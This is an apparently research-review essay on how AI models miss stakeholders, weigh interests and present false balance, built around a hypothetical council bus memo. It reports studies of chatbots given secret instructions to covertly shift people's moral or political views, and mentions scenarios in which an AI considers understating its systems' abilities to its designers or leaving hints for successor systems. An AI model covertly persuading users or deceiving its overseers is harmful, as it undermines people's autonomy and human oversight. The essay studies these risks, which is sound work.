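Models often overlook people when nobody asks about them. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave four models 100 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday personal and civic problems, and told them to think step by step before answering. Each model answered each dilemma 5 to 20 times. Depending on the model, 14.6 to 30.6 percent of the answers named at most one party with a stake in the outcome.

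They then replaced the instruction with a prompt that asked for five sections. The model had to introduce the person making the decision, list the stakeholders and what was at stake for each, follow the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, state what remained uncertain, and only then decide. Between 0 and 1.2 percent of these answers named only one party or none.

In one dilemma, a project manager's key team member has fallen seriously ill. Under the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, treated the illness as a constraint on the project and mentioned nobody but the team member. With the five-section prompt, it named six parties: the manager, the sick team member, the rest of the team, a leadership sponsor, the customers and the compliance staff.

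Answers left out uncertainty even more often. Between 50.0 and 72.3 percent of the ordinary answers committed to an action without stating any unknown or hedge, compared with 0.8 to 24.5 percent under the five-section prompt. This omission can hide a weak case. The bus memo states its forecast of three minutes saved as a fact, so the officer has no cue to ask how firm it is. If the daytime riders saved two minutes instead of three, the original memo's net gain would become a net loss of 2,500 minutes.

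### Longer answers name more people

On three of the four models, the five-section answers were several times as long as the ordinary ones, which gave them room to name more people. Cooper and Velásquez therefore estimated how many parties an answer of a given length would name under either prompt, and checked whether the five-section answers named more than that. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the advantage was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.33 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. For the two Claude models it was 0.07 and −0.04, so their five-section answers named more people only because they were longer. Those extra people are still in the text, but the reviewer has to read several times as much to find them.

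Another control used a wordier version of the ordinary instruction and limited answers to about the length of the longest five-section answers. Only 0 to 3 percent of the answers in this control named at most one party. The five-section answers still named more parties for three of the four models, and Cooper and Velásquez conclude that this is due to the structure rather than the length. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the wordier instruction also told the model to explore "every relevant perspective" and to state its uncertainty before committing.

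The result may be more useful to people who write prompts than to anyone trying to isolate the effect of length. A single clause asking for other perspectives seems to prevent most of the worst omissions. The two Claude models also did better on uncertainty with the wordier instruction, under which 0 and 4 percent of their answers lacked any hedge, compared with 20 to 25 percent under the five-section prompt.

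Removing one section of the prompt at a time had similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named fewer parties without the stakeholder section and stated far fewer unknowns without the uncertainty section, but neither removal had much effect on the other measure. Models seem to supply what they are asked for and leave out much of the rest.

Readers can't assume that the rate of 15 to 31 percent is stable. A day after the main experiment, Cooper and Velásquez ran the ordinary instruction on GPT-5.4 nano again with 30 of the dilemmas, and neither failure occurred. They suspect that the provider had updated the model in between. The paper is also inconsistent about how often this model originally failed. An appendix gives 14.6 percent, but the main results report a drop of 30 percentage points, which is impossible from that level.

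### Why a count of parties does not measure their relevance

The experiment had no human raters, and language models counted the parties instead. Two of these models gave the same count for only 55.7 percent of the answers, though their counts seldom differed by much. When an answer is near the threshold of one party, a difference of one decides whether it counts as a failure.

A more accurate count would still say nothing about who the parties are. Cooper and Velásquez also had a model rewrite the five-section prompt automatically, and scored each attempt with a penalty:

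penalty = max(0, 4 − parties named) + max(0, 2 − uncertainties stated)

An answer that names four parties and states two uncertainties has a penalty of zero, whoever the parties are. The bus memo could leave out the night riders and still have a penalty of zero if it named the daytime riders, the council, the bus company and the timetable printer, and stated uncertainty about fuel prices and the weather.

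One rewritten prompt requires at least six parties and also asks for future generations. With it, Grok's answers named 7.8 parties on average, up from 5.0 with the original five sections. Nobody checked whether the extra parties mattered to the decision or even existed. In the example of the sick colleague, the model apparently made up some details, including her name. A reviewer would have to ask whether the project has a leadership sponsor.

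It is also unclear whether naming more people improves the recommendation. Cooper and Velásquez report that the prompt makes a model's repeated decisions on the same dilemma more alike, and they present it as an aid to auditing, not a guarantee of safety. A reviewer who sees six named parties knows only that the model listed them. The list may help the reviewer notice who is missing, or it may look so thorough that the reviewer stops checking.

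### What experts expect an answer to mention

Counting the people and considerations an answer mentions doesn't show whether it left out important ones, but an expert who has studied the case can judge that. The *MoReBench* benchmark relies on such experts. In some of its 1,000 scenarios a person asks an AI for advice, and in others an AI has to act by itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the AI's reasoning. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every list.

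Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical strength. An LLM judge decides whether the reasoning meets each criterion. In a trial, the judge agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. The score is the share of the total weight that the reasoning earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

Suppose the bus memo were scored on three criteria: it mentions the night riders (+3), it says how long they would wait (+2), and it recommends closing the route tonight without notice (−3). The version without the night riders fails the two positive criteria but avoids the fault, so it gets 3 of 8 possible points, or 38 percent. Part of any score therefore comes from avoiding faults. Models are good at this, satisfying on average 81 percent of the criteria about harmful or illegal advice.

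The models did worse at identifying what matters. The researchers scored the thinking traces of 14 models, which are the reasoning a model writes before its answer, on 500 of the scenarios. The traces satisfied between 32 and 69 percent of the criteria in the category "Identifying", averaging 53 percent. Besides identifying stakeholders, this category includes noticing conflicts between considerations and avoiding unwarranted assumptions.

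One case shows how a party can drop out of reasoning that looks conscientious. An AI has developed versions of itself for mental health counselling, and considers playing down their abilities so that its designers will feel comfortable deploying them. The trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, dwells on deception and lost trust and settles on educating the designers honestly. It never considers what the AI owes to the patients who would rely on the system, which the experts had marked as critically important. A reviewer who cares about honesty would find little to object to. (Google shows only a summary of its models' thinking, so the patients may have appeared in the full version.)

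Experts scored no higher than models against such lists. For 30 of the scenarios, the researchers asked experts to write essays of about 500 words covering all relevant parties and considerations. Even the best essays earned only a little over half of the available score, about the same as the average model trace on the larger set. If philosophers asked to cover everything relevant still leave out nearly half of what other philosophers list, most of the missing items can't be serious faults.

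Length also affects the score. *MoReBench* also reports a length-adjusted version, which multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the length of the trace in characters. GPT-5, with an average trace of 3,895 characters, falls from 61.3 to 15.7, while Claude Opus 4.1, with 1,272, falls only from 50.9 to 40.0 and overtakes it. This correction seems too harsh, because a trace twice as long has to cover twice as much to get the same adjusted score, and the first few considerations in a case are usually the easiest to find.

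### When the reviewer's list is the shorter one

Zhu and Lazar replied that the benchmark had compared different tasks, since the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written answers. When the models also wrote lists, three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' criteria by weight, whereas their answers had scored 68 to 72 percent. The models can therefore list, if asked, much of what their answers leave out.

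LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 percent of the considerations, which suggests that either most of them are easy to think of or the LLM judge accepted loose matches.

Zhu and Lazar then looked for considerations that only one side had. They compared the philosophers' lists for 100 scenarios with those of 11 models, and counted a consideration as unique when neither a text-similarity measure nor an LLM judge found a counterpart on the other side. The models had 5,748 unique considerations and the philosophers 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. On average, each comparison had about five points found only in the model's list and a little over two found only in the philosopher's. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers chose scenarios in which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add.

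This matters for reviewers who compare an output with their own idea of what it should contain. If trained philosophers produce the shorter list even with ample time and a second expert to check their work, an officer with a dozen memos to approve probably will too. The officer may take the memo's extra points for padding, and cannot notice a point that is missing from both the memo and their own list.

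A longer list is not necessarily a better one, though, and much of the models' surplus consists of advice on how to reason.

| Type of consideration | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harms and benefits | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom and framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights and autonomy | 237 | 397 |
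| Role obligations | 176 | 173 |
| All types, including smaller ones | 2,542 | 5,748 |

Excluding framing and uncertainty items lowers the ratio from 2.26 to about 1.4. A typical framing item is that the response should connect its reasons to its conclusion. This is good advice, but it mentions no particular person and would apply to any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers would not count such items as moral considerations.

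The philosophers and the models made nearly the same number of unique points about consequences, where most of the affected people would be mentioned. The philosophers made more about careers and reputations, effects on institutions and the public, and relationships. The models made many more about deception and a few dozen more about dignity and humiliation, which the philosophers hardly ever raised on their own.

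The longer lists could still leave out people who would be affected. In one scenario, a journalist wonders whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list mentions the other band members, who may be blameless and would share the punishment. GPT-5.4's list includes the sensible points that the journalist should consult an editor and that a lifelong fan may be biased, but these don't make up for omitting the other musicians. In a scenario about an AI leaving technical hints for its successors, only the human list mentions the wider public, whom uncontrolled systems could harm.

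General wording in a list of criteria also makes it easier to miss that an answer has left someone out. Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite the 44 percent of human criteria that seemed too narrow under the benchmark's own rules, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. In a case about refusing medication, the original criterion was that the response explain that refusal would leave the therapist without a clear way forward, while the new one covers treatment options and future care planning. An answer can now pass without mentioning the therapist, though the original criterion may well have been unfair to good answers.

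### Picking out what matters from a messy story

Omissions are less likely in most test dilemmas than in ordinary life, because the writer has already removed the irrelevant details and introduced the people who matter. A council officer may instead have to work out who and what matters from a budget, a timetable, forty emails and a complaint about a bus shelter.

Kilov and colleagues compared the two situations in two experiments. The first used 12 dilemmas from published collections. For the second, they adapted 12 naturalistic stories that no model could have seen, removing morally loaded words and including details of no moral importance. Six models and some members of the public answered each set, and professional philosophers also answered the stories. In each experiment, nearly 600 other members of the public read pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally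 important features.

Four of the six models did significantly better than the lay answers on the tidy dilemmas and none did worse, but on the messy stories three did significantly worse and none did better. The differences were moderate. The published estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat a lay answer 53 percent of the time on the tidy dilemmas and 41 percent on the messy stories.

The clutter may not have caused the reversal. The tidy dilemmas had been public for some time and may have been in the models' training data, and the assessors came mostly from North America in one experiment and from Britain in the other. The lay answers were also better than typical, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several for each story but used each model's first attempt. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second, but it means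 an ordinary person might not have beaten the models. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the newest ones may handle clutter better.

The philosophers did no better than the lay people at picking out what mattered, which suggests that hiring ethicists as reviewers may not solve the problem. However, lay assessors made the comparisons, and they may not have given credit for subtle points that had not occurred to them.

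The same difficulty limits what the whole experiment can show about omissions. The assessors chose the better of two answers, and nobody asked them what either one left out. If both answers to a bus story left out the night riders, and the assessor overlooked them too, the result would not show the omission.

### Who goes missing, and who notices

Reviewers would benefit from knowing which parties AI outputs leave out most often. Plausible candidates are third parties outside the conversation, people not yet born, animals, and people whose lives are unlike the reviewer's. None of these four studies breaks down its omissions by party. The studies test what models and people produce, and none measures how often a human reviewer notices that a party is missing.

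Third parties may be especially easy to leave out. The forgotten patients and the blameless musicians were neither making the decision nor accused of wrongdoing, but researchers chose those cases as illustrations, so they can't establish a pattern. A *MoReBench* scenario about a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college is a small counterexample for animals, since the philosopher's list and GPT-5.4's list both include the question of whether a dormitory is a suitable home for the dog. One of the rewritten prompts in Cooper and Velásquez's experiment explicitly asks for future people, but the results give only the total number of parties, so they do not show whether future people would have appeared anyway.

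People unlike the reviewer may be missing from the benchmark as well as from the review. Of the experts who wrote the *MoReBench* criteria, 74 percent were men and 55 percent lived in the United States. A second expert from the same pool checked each list. If people of that background tend to forget some group, a model will not lose points for leaving it out.

The closest evidence about human reviewers is the observational study of research ethics boards, which found that the boards often overlooked the unexplained exclusion of a group. Those reviewers had a protocol that stated who could take part. The bus memo has no such statement, so an officer reading it would probably do worse, but nobody seems to have measured this.

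### Stakeholder lists as a check

Models name more considerations when asked for a list than they include in an answer, so an officer could ask a model to list everyone the closure would affect, without showing it the memo. The list-then-check methods for clinical notes use the same idea. Suppose the officer omits the night riders from one memo in five, and the model omits them from one list in ten. If these omissions were independent, the night riders would be missing from both the memo and the list in only one case in fifty. The omissions probably aren't independent, since both people and models may be most likely to omit those whom few documents mention.

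Reviewers may find the people a recommendation leaves out more easily by listing what it takes away than by trying to think of the people directly. The memo takes away a night bus, and it is fairly easy to work out who rides one. This method starts from something on the page, but it helps less when a decision harms people who never used what it removes.

Cooper and Velásquez also had models play the stakeholders: a decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. The three argued, and a moderator drafted a proposal that addressed all their objections. In 78 of the 82 debates that reached a final vote, all three accepted it. In the other four, the affected person or the third party rejected it, in cases where meeting one party's demand undermined another's interests. Cooper and Velásquez warn that such agreement is not consent. It also depends on who is included. A debate between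 the council, a daytime rider and the bus company could end in full agreement to close the route without anyone speaking for night riders.

People affected by a proposal can identify themselves even when a list of stakeholders omits them. A notice inside the night bus, announcing the proposal and giving a telephone number, would reach the night riders even if the officer, the model and the councillors had all left them out. It would not reach people who have yet to take a night job, and it would not help animals or future generations, so somebody still has to remember to consider all of these groups.

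## Interests weighed wrongly

Suppose the night riders see the notice and telephone the council, and the system writes the memo again:

> Closing the route would save each of 4,000 daytime riders 3 minutes a day, or 12,000 minutes in all. Each of 150 night riders would lose 70 minutes, or 10,500 minutes in all. The gains exceed the losses, so the council should close the route.

This version names both groups and gets every figure right, but it leaves unstated the assumption that a minute counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Let w be the number of daytime minutes that one night rider's minute is worth. Closure comes out ahead when

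10,500 × w < 12,000

which means when w is below about 1.14. If w is 1.2, the losses count as 12,600 minutes and closure does more harm than good. Treating each 70-minute loss as if it were 80 minutes is enough to produce a tie, and many people would go further than that for a wait outside a locked station at two in the morning.

The margin is sometimes wider. If the route carried only 20 night riders, they would lose 1,400 minutes in total, and closure would be the better option for any weight below about 8.6. An officer could then accept the memo without thinking hard about weights.

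Adding up the minutes across riders is already a moral choice. A contractualist might instead compare one night rider's 70 minutes with one daytime rider's 3. In that case, no value of w describes the disagreement.

### Where weights hide in prose

Few memos contain a number that a reviewer could change from 1 to 1.2. The wording usually carries the weight instead.

| Where the weight hides | How it could look in a bus memo | Effect |
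|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | "96 percent of affected riders would benefit" | Each rider counts once, whether the change is 3 minutes or 70 |
| Order of points | The daytime savings open the memo and the night losses come just before the recommendation | The losses look like an exception to a case already made |
| Space | Five paragraphs on daytime crowding, one sentence on the night | The reader spends little time on the larger individual loss |
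| Adjectives | "A substantial improvement" for 3 minutes, "some inconvenience" for 70 | The small change sounds bigger than the large one |
| Thresholds | "Changes affecting fewer than 200 riders are minor" | The night riders count for nothing |
| Burden of proof | "Night riders have not shown that they lack alternatives" | Any uncertainty counts against them |

Units and thresholds can do the most damage because they look like technical choices. The memo could truthfully report that closure saves the average rider 22 seconds a day, which hides the 70 minutes. A threshold can have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. If the memo ignored changes of less than five minutes as too small to notice, it would leave out the whole 12,000-minute gain, and there would be no case for closure.

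The order in which the memo discusses the groups and the space it gives each are weaker signs, since a long paragraph may only mean that its subject is complicated. Giving both groups equal space doesn't solve the problem, because it can make unequal claims look equal. The officer can test adjectives more easily by swapping the groups and asking whether the memo would still call it "some inconvenience" if 150 daytime commuters lost 70 minutes each.

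### Why one memo seldom reveals a lean

An officer can check the figure of 70 minutes in a timetable, but no reference work gives the correct value of w, and another AI system may not supply a stable one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two OpenAI models on two classic dilemmas, with 1,000 requests per dilemma for each model. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5 percent of its answers and never advised pushing the man. For o1-mini, the figures were 99.2 and 40.1 percent. Both models are old now, but a council that had switched from one to the other would have changed how much weight its AI advice gave to outcomes without anyone deciding to.

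A reviewer also learns little from a single verdict about the weight behind it. The recommendation to close the night route implies only that w is below 1.14, if the system weighs minutes at all, and that range includes values a reasonable person could hold. Suppose a second memo concerns a late bus to another suburb. Closing it would gain 6,000 minutes and lose 3,000, but the system recommends keeping it, which implies a w above 2. No single weight fits both memos, but an officer who reads each one on its own will find nothing wrong with either. The second bus may stop somewhere more dangerous, which would justify the difference, or the system may favour the sort of people who live there.

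Chance makes a bias even harder to detect. Suppose an even-handed system would side with the night riders in 50 percent of close cases, and a biased one in 40 percent. An officer who accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly suspecting the even-handed system and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the biased one would need to review about 200 close cases, and few officers will see that many.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested models on many dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to choose whom to endanger. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, but tended to apply them more uncompromisingly. This difference in strength changes a verdict only when another interest conflicts with the preference.

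Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, went further and estimated the weights themselves. In one of their scenarios, somebody has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model learns the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". A theory of polite speech, which psychologists had already fitted to human answers, gives each reply a total value:

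total value = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Information is how well a listener could work out the true rating from the reply, and kindness is how high a rating the reply suggests. Impression is how clearly the reply conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen to have. The theory predicts that speakers choose more valuable replies more often, so the researchers could estimate the weights a, b and c from how often each reply was chosen. Models with a reasoning step put more weight on information relative to kindness. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted models' weights more than they shift people's.

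A single reply calling a one-star cake "not amazing" would fit many combinations of weights, and narrowing them down takes a large number of replies. The method also depends on a theory of how informative and how kind each reply is. An officer has no such theory for the sentences in a memo.

Even across many cases, the weight a model appears to give an interest can come from how the question is laid out. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up.

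### Leans towards inaction and towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best-known comparison with human judgement. In its first study, four models and 285 Americans responded to the same 22 problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

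A bias towards inaction would help the night riders, because doing nothing keeps their bus running. But if the council had closed the route last year and was now considering whether to reopen it, with the same figures, that bias would count against the same 150 people. Some difference between the two cases may be fair because people plan their lives around a bus that exists, but it would have to be based on that reason and not on a general reluctance to recommend change.

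In problems that set self-interest against the common good, the models also endorsed sacrifices, such as giving money away or helping a competitor, more often than people did. Someone who asks for advice about their own life might therefore get an answer that gives their interests less weight than they would, and the reader may well mistake this for high-mindedness.

The final study suggests that training for use as a chatbot produces the biases. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for chat showed both biases strongly, while the version without fine-tuning and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. According to Dolan, Maier attributes this to developers aligning the model with what the company and its users regarded as good chatbot behaviour. If he is right, people who rated one answer at a time were rewarding a bias they could not see in single answers.

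A simple check for yes-no bias is to ask both "Should the council close the route?" and "Should the council keep the route?" and see whether the answers are consistent. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that this check can't separate a bias toward a verdict from a bias toward the word "yes" or "no" or toward that word's position on the page. He varied the three separately in 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 dilemmas. The largest apparent biases were almost entirely reactions to words and positions. In several of the newest models, reversing the question made almost no difference to the answers, yet the fuller test found a bias toward one verdict of up to 0.42 on Huang's measure, so an officer who asks the question both ways and gets consistent answers has not ruled out bias. Asking the models to reason first changed the pattern of biases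 without removing them.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can also weigh considerations differently from people and still reach the same verdicts. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for some types of case, select the principles behind each judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the cases.

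People and models agreed much less on the principles. The study measured overlap as the number of principles that two judges both chose, divided by the number that either chose. Between people and models, the overlap was 0.350 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.235 for cases about duties and excuses. The overlap between one person and another was only somewhat higher, at 0.420 and 0.265. The three leading models overlapped far more with each other, at 0.687 and 0.478.

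The principles that people and models chose are better evidence of a lean. In the cases about excuses, people cited promise-keeping most often, in 26.9 percent of their choices. The models cited it much less, and cited harm, respect and justice more often than people did. In one case, a driver declines to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The people and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

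Such a difference can stay hidden until two principles conflict. Suppose the council had promised the hospital's night staff that their bus would run until 2030. A system that gives promises too little weight could agree with people on hundreds of ordinary cases and still recommend closing the route. An officer who had read those earlier outputs would have good reason to trust the system, even though it weighs promises wrongly.

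The human data in this comparison are limited. Three annotators from a pool of five labeled each case, and all five had a broadly Central European background. Also, the principles a model selects may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

### Committing to a verdict before explaining it

How much weight a model gives an interest can depend on whether it states its verdict before or after its explanation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models in both orders, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who is to blame in a personal conflict. Changing the order altered 22.8 percent of the verdicts, compared with about 8.3 percent when the same question was repeated.

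The true gap is probably smaller for ordinary conflicts. The test of order used 100 posts, chosen so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. The 8.3 percent comes from the full collection, where more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party alone, which was the most stable kind.

The models' verdicts were also slightly more one-sided when they came before the explanation. The models blamed exactly one party in 71.0 percent of verdict-first answers and 67.2 percent of explanation-first answers. This difference is small given how many verdicts changed, so most of the changes must have offset each other. The changes in individual verdicts may matter more to a reviewer than the overall shift, because the officer gets only one memo, in the order the software's designer chose, and can't tell whether the other order would have produced a different recommendation.

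The storyteller's point of view mattered about as much. When the researchers retold the posts in a neutral first or third person, the models changed 24.3 percent of their verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent after trivial edits such as adding a remark about the weather. The models also explained their verdicts more confidently for the retold versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story can subtly change who seems responsible, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. The four models were GPT-4.1 and others of its generation. Models with a reasoning step were unstable too, changing 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

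### Uniform answers to hard choices

Some choices force people to give up one thing they hold sacred to protect another. *Crocodile Tears*, a working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu from Harvard's Allen Lab, tested four models on such choices, running each model 15 times. In one scenario, a chief executive can afford safer factories or less pollution, but not both. In 52 of the 60 trials (87 percent), the model chose worker safety or, in the other version of the test, flood prevention, whereas people in earlier research had split about evenly. The models still rated these choices about twice as hard as choices between a sacred value and money (4.69 against 2.30).

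Hubbard and colleagues interpret this as a show of anguish over a decision that a fixed set of values has already determined. If they are right, a reviewer could easily mistake the anguish for careful weighing.

The data can be interpreted in other ways. Worker safety and flood prevention were both listed as Option 1. In routine choices with nothing sacred at stake, the models picked Option 1 in 26 trials and Option 2 in only three, so some of the uniformity could be a preference for whatever comes first. The comparison with people is also uneven, because fifteen runs of one model resemble one person answering 15 times, and a person who answered consistently would not seem strangely certain. The models were also less emphatic on the hard choices than on the ones that set a sacred value against money. They averaged 2.65 on the former and 1.48 on the latter, on a scale where lower numbers favoured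 Option 1 more strongly.

The uniformity could still matter outside the laboratory. If a thousand town councils all asked the same system about a close case, perhaps none would keep its buses, whereas some would if each council asked a different official. A council looking only at its own case couldn't detect this pattern.

### Whether people notice a steady lean

These studies measure how models weigh interests, but none reports how often reviewers miss errors in that weighing. Maier told Dolan that his team had not examined how users react to biased advice. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use a deliberately biased chatbot.

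In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 participants rated how immoral acts were on a scale of 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. The average rating of acts in the first group fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had rated an act below 5, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and to 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

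People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time, which would produce the same pattern. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

The paper describes the participants as unaware of the attempt to persuade them, but nobody seems to have asked them. The researchers inferred this because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. A person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it just as much.

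A much larger field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found far less influence. It assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.36, or 21 points, for the single open conversation.

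The two results are compatible. The Hong Kong participants spent several minutes discussing each act with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, while people in the field experiment may rarely have brought up the policy. People in the field experiment also already had a view on the policy, whereas the moral scenarios were probably new to the participants who rated them.

A reviewer's position falls somewhere between the two. The bus memo openly recommends closure, and the officer has to read it closely, so exposure is high. Only the weight it gives to the interests involved is hidden. The field experiment gives good reason to doubt that occasional slanted remarks will gradually change an officer's values, but less reason to doubt that a memo arguing its case at length would. Neither experiment asked anyone to look for a slant, and a person may miss one without being persuaded, or notice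 it and be persuaded anyway.

Reviewers may also challenge an AI system less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. An officer who would question the phrase "some inconvenience" in a colleague's draft may accept it in one written by the system.

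Telling people about the slant helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing that a chatbot was intended to persuade reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each, whereas a label had little effect. But someone has to know about a slant to disclose it, and the maker of the council's system, unlike the maker of a chatbot built to persuade, may not know that it undervalues promises.

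### When a disputed weight is an error

An officer who sends the memo back for giving the night riders too little weight may simply disagree with its weighting, since a range of values for w is defensible. This objection is often right, so not every unwelcome verdict should count as a moral error. But it fails in three kinds of case.

A system may weigh interests inconsistently. The memos on the two late buses imply a w below 1.14 for one group of riders and above 2 for another. Each value might be defensible alone, but using both needs a reason, and a difference in postcode alone isn't one. The officer can establish this without deciding what a night rider's minute is worth. A verdict that changes with the order of the answer or the wording of the question is also inconsistent.

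Other weights are indefensible, such as counting the night riders' minutes as zero, or discounting them even slightly because shift workers seldom vote. Reviewers should find these errors the easiest to argue about if the weight is explicit in the memo.

The most common failure may be that the verdict depends on an undisclosed weight. Even if a weight of 1 is reasonable, the councillors can't accept or reject it if they don't know the memo uses it. They will think they are approving only a calculation, when they are also approving a moral view that some of them would reject.

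A memo needs to state only the weights that could change its verdict. Human officials leave weights unstated too, and a memo that defended every one would be unreadable. The memo could reasonably leave out the weight with 20 night riders, when the tipping point is 8.6, but not with 150, when it is 1.14. Hubbard and colleagues similarly recommend that models state the weights they assign to different values, or else flag the ambiguity and make no recommendation. Stating the weights works only if they are the ones that produced the verdict.

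The officer can make the bus memo more honest without knowing the system's real weights. Dividing the 12,000 minutes saved by day by the 10,500 lost at night gives about 1.14, so the memo can recommend closing the route if a minute lost at night matters less than 1.14 times as much as a minute saved by day. Councillors who would never have questioned the original recommendation can argue about that condition. This method doesn't work when the interests have no common unit, such as travel time and a council's promise to keep the hospital staff's bus until 2030.

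## False balance

A system can avoid deciding how much weight each side deserves by setting out both and leaving the choice to the councillors. This is often right, but it becomes false balance when the memo presents two positions as equally supported even though one has stronger evidence or reasons behind it.

False balance usually starts from a good intention. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of techniques that slant the news, journalists present both sides so that readers can form their own opinions. This misleads readers when journalists do the same with facts that anyone can check. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the controversy over the painkiller and autism, reports that news coverage in September 2025 presented the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as if they were equally valid.

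### A test in two questions

An officer can test a balanced passage with two questions:

1. Is the dispute about evidence or about values?
2. Does the space given to each side match its support?

A side's support on a question of evidence consists of the findings and the judgement of people who have studied them, while on a question of values it is the strength of the side's reasons, which can't be measured by counting the people who agree.

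Suppose the bus memo contains this passage:

> Opinion is divided on whether closure would delay the night riders. The riders say they would get home over an hour later. The bus company expects they would hardly notice.

This dispute is about evidence, and the timetable settles it. The next way home is a train more than an hour later. The memo gives the company's unsupported view as much space as the correct one, when it should state the 70-minute loss as a fact.

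Another passage reads:

> Some councillors will want to save as many minutes as possible. Others will think it wrong to take more than an hour from a few people to save many people three minutes each.

No timetable can settle this question, and both views have serious defenders. It is therefore fair for the memo to give them equal space, and an officer who deleted either sentence would make it worse.

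A dispute about values can still be falsely balanced. If the memo gave equal space to the view that shift workers' time counts for less because they seldom vote, it would make an indefensible position look respectable. Other disputes combine questions of fact and value, which have to be separated before the test works. Whether the night bus is "essential" depends partly on the factual question of how many riders have another way home, and partly on the moral question of what the council owes to those who don't.

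Honest uncertainty can look like false balance. If one survey put the daytime saving at two minutes and an equally good one put it at four, the memo should report both. This hedge is about something specific and should disappear once better evidence arrives. False balance is harder to recognise than a refusal to answer, because a falsely balanced memo looks finished, while a refusal shows the officer that the work isn't done.

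### Why an even-handed form hides the error

A reviewer who suspects bias will probably look for a missing side or a loaded adjective. A falsely balanced passage has neither, so the reviewer won't catch it this way.

Neutral wording seems to lower suspicion. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), readers perceived somewhat less bias in news stories that a language model had reworded neutrally, though the effect was smaller than simulations using models as readers had predicted. People are also more easily influenced by a source that appears neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT changed people's beliefs less, and people pushed back more, after a short message implied that it leaned against their party.

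However, readers don't always prefer balance. In an experiment described by the American Press Institute, 436 students rated a news article as less biased and more credible when it gave evidence to resolve a factual dispute than when it only reported the competing claims. This is encouraging for anyone who wants memos to say which side is right. But a student could find the unresolved article less satisfying without realising that one of its claims was false, and an officer normally has no resolved version of a memo to compare it with.

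### How people rated balanced answers

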